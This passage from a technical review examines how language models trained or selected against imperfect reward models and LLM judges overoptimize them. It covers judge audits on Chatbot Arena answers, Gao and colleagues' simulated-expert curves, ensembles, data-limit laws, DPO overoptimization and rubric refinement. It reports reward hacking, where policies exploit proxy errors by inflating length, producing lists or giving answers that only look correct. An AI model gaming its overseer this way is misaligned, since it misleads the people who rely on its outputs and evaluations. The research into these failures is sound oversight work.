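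The experiments by Razin and colleagues fit both accounts. Reward models with high variance raised the gold score faster, but accurate ones typically reached a given gold score with less KL divergence. They note that developers commonly train for only a few epochs, partly to avoid overoptimization. In such short runs, an overseer's errors on common, mid-scoring outputs can matter more than a rare mistake on the best-scoring ones. Mistakes on the best-scoring outputs become relatively more important as training gets longer or the KL penalty gets weaker, and when the starting policy already produces the overseer's false positives often.

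## Audits on fixed sets of outputs

Researchers can test an overseer's choices without training anything. They collect several outputs for each prompt and have both the overseer and a reference (experts, an answer key or a stronger model) score all of them. Then they look up the reference score of the output that the overseer scored highest. Every overseer judges the same outputs, so any difference in the results comes from the overseers, not the policy. However, a pool of a few outputs per prompt will usually miss rare false positives and outputs that only training would make common.

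### An audit of Chatbot Arena answers

Landesberg audited a language model judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge gave each answer a score from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
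|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with tied judge scores | 67% |
| Untied pairs in the right order | 67.6% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% (25% by chance) |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Landesberg's other figures imply that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average reference score was about 0.76 for a random answer, 0.78 for the judge's choice and 0.85 for the best available answer. Perfect selection would therefore have improved on random choice by only about 0.09, and the judge achieved about a fifth of that gain.

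Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Given these shares, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47.

For the same reason, a developer can raise the pooled correlation without improving selection. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to match the reference more closely, keeping the scores in the same order. The pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

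### Failure within prompts and failure at the top

This audit shows that a judge can be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt, but not that it is worse on the answers it scores highest. In the normal model, where an overseer is equally reliable at every score level, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. That gives a predicted recovery of 27%, not far above the actual 21%, whereas using the pooled correlation as the forecast gives 47%. Switching to the within-prompt correlation removes most of the error, even though it gives no extra weight to the highest-scoring answers.

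The closest thing to a test of the judge's accuracy by score level compares prompts rather than individual answers. When several answers tied for the top score, the judge's choice fell short of the best answer by an average of 0.124 on prompts where the judge's average score was below 0.7, and by 0.052 on prompts where it was above 0.9. These results don't suggest that the judge is less accurate at high scores, though good answers also leave less room for a large shortfall.

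Landesberg repeated the audit with five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, recovery was within about six points of the within-prompt correlation, as the normal model predicts. The pooled correlation overstated recovery for all five judges but ranked them in the same order. A developer choosing among them would therefore have picked the right one from the pooled figures, but five judges are too few to show that this usually works.

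Another test used 512 math problems with 32 answers each, graded right or wrong against an answer key. Differences between problems made up only 30% of the variance in correctness, so they had less effect on the pooled correlation, which was 0.38, compared with 0.30 within prompts. Recovery was about 30%.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Ties were common because the judge used only about 20 different scores. On 99% of 500 sampled prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so chance usually decided the winner.

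Landesberg therefore showed a judge two answers at once and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, separate scoring had produced a tie although one answer was better according to the reference. The pairwise judge nearly always chose one answer in these cases and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the answers were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart.

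These figures are for best-of-2, and 500 of the pairs matched an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one, which made recovery look better. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, having the judge compare every pair of answers worked worse than having it score each answer separately. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scoring to 12.3% with pairwise judging for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, although pairwise judging used more than twice as many tokens. Pairwise judging can reveal preferences that tied scores hide, but its gain in best-of-2 may not carry over to larger sets.

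### Doubts about the reference and the candidates

The reference scores in the main audit probably came from a language model. Landesberg took them from an existing dataset, which appears to be the one that Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. That dataset has the same five policies as the audit, including one that wrote deliberately bad answers, and also began with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 produced its reference scores. If it is the same dataset, the audit measures agreement with GPT-5, not with people, and GPT-5.2's lead over the other judges might partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5.

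It is also unclear which model was the judge in the main audit. Landesberg names GPT-5, which would mean that GPT-5's scores agreed only weakly with its own scores from another occasion. But GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% in the 40-prompt test, even when it scored answers separately. Landesberg and Narayan used a much cheaper judge, GPT-4.1-nano, so the main audit may have reused that model's scores, in which case the 21% was measured on a weak judge.

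The choice of candidates matters just as much. Adding the deliberately bad answers to the pool raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling the original four answers apart. The original four also came from a mixture of models and instructions, whereas best-of-n usually draws from one policy. A pilot with four new answers from a single model had a pooled correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%, though it covered 24 prompts.

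Landesberg did not train a model on any judge's scores, so the audit cannot show how these errors would affect training. Landesberg and Narayan used a sample of one policy's answers to learn what reference score to expect for each judge score. The conversion was accurate on average for three similar policies, but it overrated the deliberately bad answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A check on the starting policy's outputs may therefore become invalid once training has changed those outputs enough.

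### Finer score scales

A language-model judge can also avoid ties by using the probability it assigns to each possible score before writing one. An ordinary judge reports one score and discards the probabilities. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another answer a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge would most likely score both answers 5, but the weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

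The researchers tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. It gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of pairs with ordinary scores, and in none with averaged scores. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of score levels in the calculation increased from 1 to 20.

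In one pair of attempts, the gain came from breaking ties. An agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful attempt checked the new query against the original on the real database, while the failed one used an altered copy for part of the check. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, the ordinary judge preferred the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking each tie with a coin toss would have made it right about 56 times. Averaging over the same five points made it right 69 times, and averaging over a 20-point scale made it right 77 times. But the averaged scores also favored the failed attempt 31 times on the five-point scale and 23 times on the 20-point scale, which the ordinary judge never did.

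Kwok and colleagues then used the method to select whole attempts, adding separate scores for three criteria and averaging eight evaluations of each.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Average attempt | Selected attempt | Perfect selection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1 each from 3 models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

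SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software problems from GitHub. Always using the strongest of the three models would have solved 76.8% of them, and selection added 1.4 points. On both benchmarks, selection missed most of the possible gain, even with no tied scores and a pairwise accuracy of about 77% on Terminal-Bench. In best-of-2, that accuracy would mean a recovery of about 55%, although the researchers measured the accuracy on a different set of attempts.

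A finer scale cannot help if the judge has no preference between the answers. When Landesberg had a judge score each answer five times and averaged the results, ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, reducing a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%, while reducing it to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%. Having only 20 levels therefore does little harm by itself, and the problem in the main audit was probably that most of the judge's scores fell on a few of those levels.

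### A judge that exaggerates differences

A judge can agree well with experts and still give distorted scores. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 questions about European business decisions. Two experts graded each answer from six leading models, using a five-part rubric, a checklist of requirements and a preference ranking. This took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro then judged the same answers in the same three ways.

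The judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Kendall's tau was 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and an expert, depending on the form of grading, and 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. But on the rubric, the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. Its average scores for the six models ranged from 2.72 to 4.54, while the experts' ranged from 3.04 to 4.14. On the checklist, it gave the best model nearly the same score as the experts did (61.0% against 61.9%) but gave the weakest a much lower one (27.2% against 37.8%).

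Arnal and colleagues conclude that the exaggerated spread inflated the judge's correlation with people. Stretching the scores cannot by itself raise the correlation, because Kendall's tau depends only on their order. Their explanation could work if the judge exaggerated the general differences between models relative to the differences between particular answers. It would then rank the models in much the same order on every question. That order could easily match one expert's ranking better than a second expert's ranking would, since each expert's ranking includes random error.

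In the extreme case, a judge could recognize each model's style and always rank the models in the same order. Such a judge might agree fairly well with experts, but it would be useless for choosing between several answers from one model, which best-of-n and GRPO require. *EuroExec* does not show how close DeepSeek V4-Pro came to this, because each model wrote only one answer per question. It also tested only one judge.

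The judge's range of average rubric scores was about 1.65 times the experts' range. If the judge stretched scores for answers to the same prompt by that much, a developer training with a KL penalty would need to raise the penalty coefficient β by the same factor to compensate.

The researchers also tried two older automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. On 32 questions with expert-written answers, the five best models had ROUGE scores of 0.41 to 0.43, and the weakest had 0.36. ROUGE distinguished the weakest model but barely separated the others, whose rubric scores from experts ranged from 3.30 to 4.15.

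### Translation and summarization metrics

Researchers in machine translation had already encountered this problem. WMT, an annual conference, tests automatic metrics by correlating their scores for translation systems with human ratings. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) re-examined the 2019 results. Leading metrics had correlations as high as 0.9 across all systems, but when the organizers compared only the best four systems, the correlation fell towards zero or became negative for 7 of the 18 language pairs. The metrics seemed to fail on the best translations.

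Mathur and colleagues checked this by calculating the correlation between metric scores and human ratings for every group of four neighboring systems, from the worst to the best. The correlations were unstable and showed no consistent trend as quality rose. In German–English translation, BLEU had a perfect correlation with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth and a correlation of −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Four systems are far too few to estimate a correlation reliably, because even if a metric and the human ratings were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely.

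They considered outliers a more serious problem. A metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings of 22 English–German systems, but removing two outliers reduced it to −0.01. The correlation had been high because YiSi-2 separated those two systems from the rest, much as the deliberately bad answers inflated the figures in Landesberg's audit. They also found that an improvement of one or two BLEU points, typical of published work, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time.

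Some evidence even points in the opposite direction. Mathur and colleagues cite a study by Marina Fomicheva and Lucia Specia, which found that metrics were better at distinguishing among good translations of individual sentences than among bad ones.

In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) pointed out that researchers had validated summarization metrics on old collections of summaries, most of which were worse than those modern systems produce. Metrics that gave similar results on those collections gave very different results on higher-scoring summaries. Without human ratings of such summaries, Peyrard could not tell which metrics were wrong.

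Bhandari and colleagues replied that the metrics disagree within any narrow range of scores, not just the highest. They also examined whether agreement between metrics depends on factors such as how easy the source text is to summarize and how far the summary departs from its wording.

The reply removes the evidence that metrics are especially weak on high-scoring summaries, but choosing between several good summaries is still hard. Human ratings of high-scoring summaries, which Peyrard called for, would still be the way to find out which metric to trust for that choice.

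## Experiments with a simulated expert

Measuring how quality changes as a developer optimizes harder requires gold scores at many stages of selection or training, which an audit of a fixed set of outputs cannot provide. Collecting that many human grades is expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the experts. Many later studies have copied their design, although the original models, from the GPT-3 family, are now very old.

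The simulated expert, or gold model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The experiment had four steps:

1. The starting policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons in this way and held back a tenth for validation.
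3. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score as optimization increased.

### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that two constants, a and b, were enough to describe the gold score as a function of d for each proxy and method. The rest of the table follows from their formulas.

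| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Value of d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) Halving b therefore doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

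The gain declines slowly after the peak, because best-of-n takes so many draws to move far from the original distribution. If the peak is at 4 nats (about best-of-150), drawing ten times as many outputs loses only about 6% of the gain. Losing all of it would take about 25 million draws.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very short runs.

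They also suggest what the constants mean. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent normal noise, some of the optimization would only raise the noise, but the gold score would keep rising, as in the normal selection model. They call this regressional Goodhart and think it lowers a. They attribute the gold score's eventual fall, and so b, mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves outputs away from the proxy's training data to where its scores track quality less well. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it.

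If this is right, retraining the proxy on the current policy's outputs should help. If a and b stay the same after each retraining and the distances d add up, splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. At the point where a single run would peak, three rounds would more than double the gain. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

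### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit every proxy size, and *b* fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes.

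With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, though no simple formula could describe the pattern. New comparisons helped much more than repeated passes over the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing would give 0.693. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

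Validation loss is an average over ordinary pairs of outputs. If it predicted the result of heavy selection, there would be less need to measure accuracy on the best-scoring outputs separately. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it does. Proxies with equal loss tended to reach similar gold scores at best-of-1,000, regardless of whether the loss was due to their size or their data.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the main results with open models. But among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Average accuracy may therefore be a poor guide when overseers are nearly equal in it, though it may be a fair one when they differ greatly.

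Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no explicit KL penalty. Adding one did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it offered no benefit over stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In the replication by Coste and colleagues, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 prevented overoptimization against a single proxy but significantly lowered the gold score.

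The replication also suggests that severe overoptimization is hard to reach under best-of-n. Even with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, Coste and colleagues found the decline hard to see, so they flipped a quarter of the training labels to make it clearer.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for it in September 2026. If a developer trains a proxy on M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in gold score grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

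In their model, every possible output has its own gold score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the outputs relevant. The limit from the KL divergence is σ√(2K), whose proof the theory of best-of-n selection has already supplied. The limit from the data comes from counting:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt.
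2. The comparisons carry no information about any other output, so its expected gold score is just the average.
3. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant outputs that appear in the comparisons.
4. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

After allowing for the random number of relevant outputs, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however the developer trains the proxy. With enough data, a developer can reach at least about 70% of this limit by comparing every pair among √(2M) outputs. This takes about M comparisons and gives a complete ranking, so the policy can pick the best of about p√(2M) outputs. Random labelling errors don't change the form of the law.

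To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the simulated expert and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A Qwen3 policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

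For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, the line in √log M explained 97.2%. Reweighting the answers by exp(proxy score/β), as ideal KL-penalized training would, gave similar results. When random labelling flipped about a third of the labels, the fits explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation.

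The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is weaker evidence for √log M specifically. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and the difference between the two fits was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for the larger proxies, although the fits are hard to tell apart because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range tested. The assumptions are also unrealistic. Real reward models generalize from the outputs they have seen to others, and the gold scores that the researchers plotted for four prompts were skewed towards low values.

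The law implies that the KL divergence should grow as log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies another 0.69 nats, which for best-of-n means doubling n. Because p is unknown, we can use the rule to adjust a KL budget when the data grow, but not to choose the initial budget. The law also predicts steeply diminishing returns from more data, since 500 times as much data raised √log M by only 40%.

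The theory explains why the gain has a ceiling, but not why the gold score falls afterwards. In the model, an ideal proxy would score each output at its expected gold score given the comparisons. Optimizing harder against this proxy could never lower the expected gold score, so the fall must come from differences between trained proxies and the ideal one. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or train a policy.

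### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on comparisons without first training a reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective and solves it for the proxy score, which equals β × log(new probability/starting probability) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO uses this implicit score in place of a separate reward model's score, and adjusts the policy until it is higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

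Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. Their gold score was the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

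Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL constraint, the policies often did best after training on a quarter of the data, so the decline did not require repeated training on the same comparisons. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, like their formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The win rates came from only 256 prompts, so each has a standard error of about three percentage points, and small differences between curves mean little.

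Rafailov and colleagues also measured how often the implicit score ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no clear relationship with the win rate. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons was therefore a poor predictor of the quality of the policy's own answers.

They attribute this to the comparisons leaving the policy's behavior on other outputs almost unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and another in which B beats A. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A policy can meet this condition by giving each a probability of one half, or by always giving the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated environment, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to outputs absent from the data.

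The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) regards overoptimization in reinforcement learning, direct alignment and best-of-n as evidence of a common mechanism, in which optimization amplifies whatever the proxy fails to capture. The methods produce similar curves, but in different ways. In DPO, no overseer scores new outputs during training, so a bad output can gain probability only through the way the policy generalizes from the comparisons, not by receiving a high score.

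### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a bad output that scores well on one may not score well on the others. Coste and colleagues tested this with groups of five proxy reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

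When selecting the best of 12,500 outputs, ensembles raised the gold score by up to about 30% over the average single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Reward scores have no natural zero, so win rates are easier to interpret than these percentages. With the noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three kinds of ensemble beat single proxies on about 58% of prompts, where 50% would mean no improvement. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, averaging beat single proxies on 72% of prompts and the disagreement penalty did so on 74%.

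Under best-of-n, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement removed any visible overoptimization, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single proxy required. During training against the average of proxies with noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. The disagreement penalty limited the increase to about 20%. Without it, training was evidently finding outputs that only some of the proxies rated highly.

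Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models in each group had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

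Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 outputs more than half the time, even though their average accuracy was almost identical. Each model's winners also got markedly lower scores from models with a different pretraining run. Overseers with similar average accuracy can therefore disagree about which output is best, though their choices may be equally good.

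Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n on the Reddit task, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's on an average of 85.3% of prompts, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble built from five separate runs.

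Even these more varied ensembles rewarded the same flaws during reinforcement learning. About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the source. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble could not penalize these changes because its members all scored them as improvements.

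In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for ideal KL-penalized training with bounded scores. As a developer averages the scores of more independently trained proxies, the expected gold score approaches what training on the average of infinitely many such proxies would produce. The upper bound on the gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of proxies, so going from 5 to 20 halves it. Adding more proxies does not remove errors that they all share.

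Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that put several scoring layers on one shared network, train small add-ons to it, or average the weights of several reward models. Members that start from the same pretrained model are likely to share many errors. Using several language models as judges has not solved the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training on math problems was smoother with a group of evaluators than with a single one, but with long enough training, the group's reward rose while accuracy against the answer key fell.

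### What a simulated expert can and cannot show

The main advantage of a simulated expert is that researchers can change the proxy's size, data or label noise separately and then measure the whole curve. Coste and colleagues generated and scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts in about 700 hours of GPU time, far more than people could realistically grade. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found has also appeared with other models and other gold standards, so it is not specific to their setup.

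However, these gold scores measure agreement with another reward model. If people prefer answers that only look correct, the gold model can learn the same preference, and optimization can lower real quality without lowering the gold score. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Only experiments with human raters can begin to measure this part of the problem, and raters also mistake answers that look correct for correct ones.

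One example shows the gold model making a mistake. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy chose the right answer, "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which got −0.34. At n = 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, which got 0.55, more than the right answer. A curve of gold scores for this riddle would show the move from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

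Errors that the proxy and gold models share can make overoptimization look milder than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. They then used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, and found more cases in which further training made the outputs worse. In Gao and colleagues' design, the proxy learns directly from the gold model's labels, so the two likely share errors too. Flipping labels at random does not reproduce this problem, because random errors do not consistently favor any one kind of bad output.

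### Errors at the top or growing error everywhere

A falling gold score has two possible explanations. The overseer may give its highest scores to bad outputs, which optimization then favors. Alternatively, training may move the outputs so far from the overseer's training data that it judges all of them less accurately.

The second explanation does not apply to best-of-n, because the policy never changes. As n grows, each new winner has a higher proxy score than the one it replaces, so if the average gold score falls, the new winners must be worse on average. The falling part of a best-of-n curve is therefore direct evidence of errors on the best-scoring outputs, but it does not show what caused them. In the example by Kwa and colleagues, the cause was noisy scores for middling outputs.

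None of these experiments shows how much accuracy on the best-scoring outputs matters compared with average accuracy. Larger proxies and more data probably improve accuracy across the whole range of scores, so the gain in gold score could come from any part of it. A direct test would need overseers with the same average accuracy but different accuracy on the best-scoring outputs. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues come close to this, but they differ in unknown ways.

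Results from reinforcement learning and direct alignment don't rule out either explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at intervals during reinforcement learning and found that the rank correlation between reward models fell, especially with a weak KL penalty. These were ordinary samples from the policy, not just its best-scoring outputs, so the result seems to support the explanation that error grows across all outputs. But a trained policy's summaries may also be more alike, which would lower the correlation through range restriction even if the reward models were as accurate as before. The correlation also measures how well the reward models agree with each other, not with people.

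A formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues could help separate the explanations. Under ideal KL-penalized training, the gain in gold score equals the covariance, over the starting policy's outputs, between the gold score and exp(proxy score/β) divided by its average. Researchers could estimate this gain from graded samples before any training and compare it with a trained policy's gain at the same KL divergence. If both gains began to fall at about the same KL divergence, errors on the starting policy's best-scoring outputs would be enough to explain the decline. If the trained policy's gain began to fall at a much lower KL divergence, something else would have to be involved.

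Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose using the formula to choose between reward models, but their experiments did not compare a proxy with a separate gold score. They found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit on reward at a given KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO earned much less. A policy trained with one of those three methods can therefore fall short for reasons unrelated to the overseer's errors, and a fair comparison would have to allow for that. The range is also limited, because reweighting 10,000 samples cannot represent a policy more than 9.2 nats from the starting one.

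## Training experiments that vary the overseer

Several research groups have trained the same starting policy against different overseers and compared the results. These experiments are a more direct test than the simulated-expert studies of which overseer errors matter in training. Most use rubrics. A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria for a single prompt. A language model, called the verifier, checks whether an answer meets each criterion. The proxy score is the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total weight.

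### Refining rubrics on the two best-scoring answers

Having proved that errors at the top matter most under a KL penalty, Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to make rubrics more accurate on very good answers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A language model scores a pool of answers from other models against the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or rewrites criteria to capture how they differ.
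4. The process returns to step 2 with the new rubric.

In one medical example, two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. Only one called for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 added a criterion for the scan, among other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier and changing only the rubrics. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "great and diverse" ones from 16 leading models. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred each trained policy's answer to that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last column gives the policy's score out of 100 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics.

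| Training | General prompts | Chatbot Arena | Health | Finance | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 17.2 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 30.0 |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 29.1 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 31.6 |
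| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 33.5 |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 35.1 |

In every domain except finance, which had a separate set of test prompts, each trained policy's win rate comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Some differences between neighboring rows could therefore be due to chance, but the overall rise in the health domain, from 21.7% to 34.4%, is far too large for chance to explain.

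Longer training widened the gap. In health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark score. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four great and diverse pairs declined much later.

To check that the refinements had worked, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers from Qwen3-8B and on pairs of weak answers from the untrained policy.

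| Rubrics | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Comparing the rows for one good pair and one great pair comes close to testing the effect of accuracy on strong answers alone. Rubrics refined on a great pair were 3.6 points more accurate on strong answers and 1.2 points less accurate on weak ones, and training with them produced policies with higher win rates on all four sets of prompts. This supports the claim, although both differences in accuracy are small for a sample of 1,000 prompts. The last two rows support the claim less well, because the best policies came from the rubrics that were most accurate on weak answers, not on strong ones.

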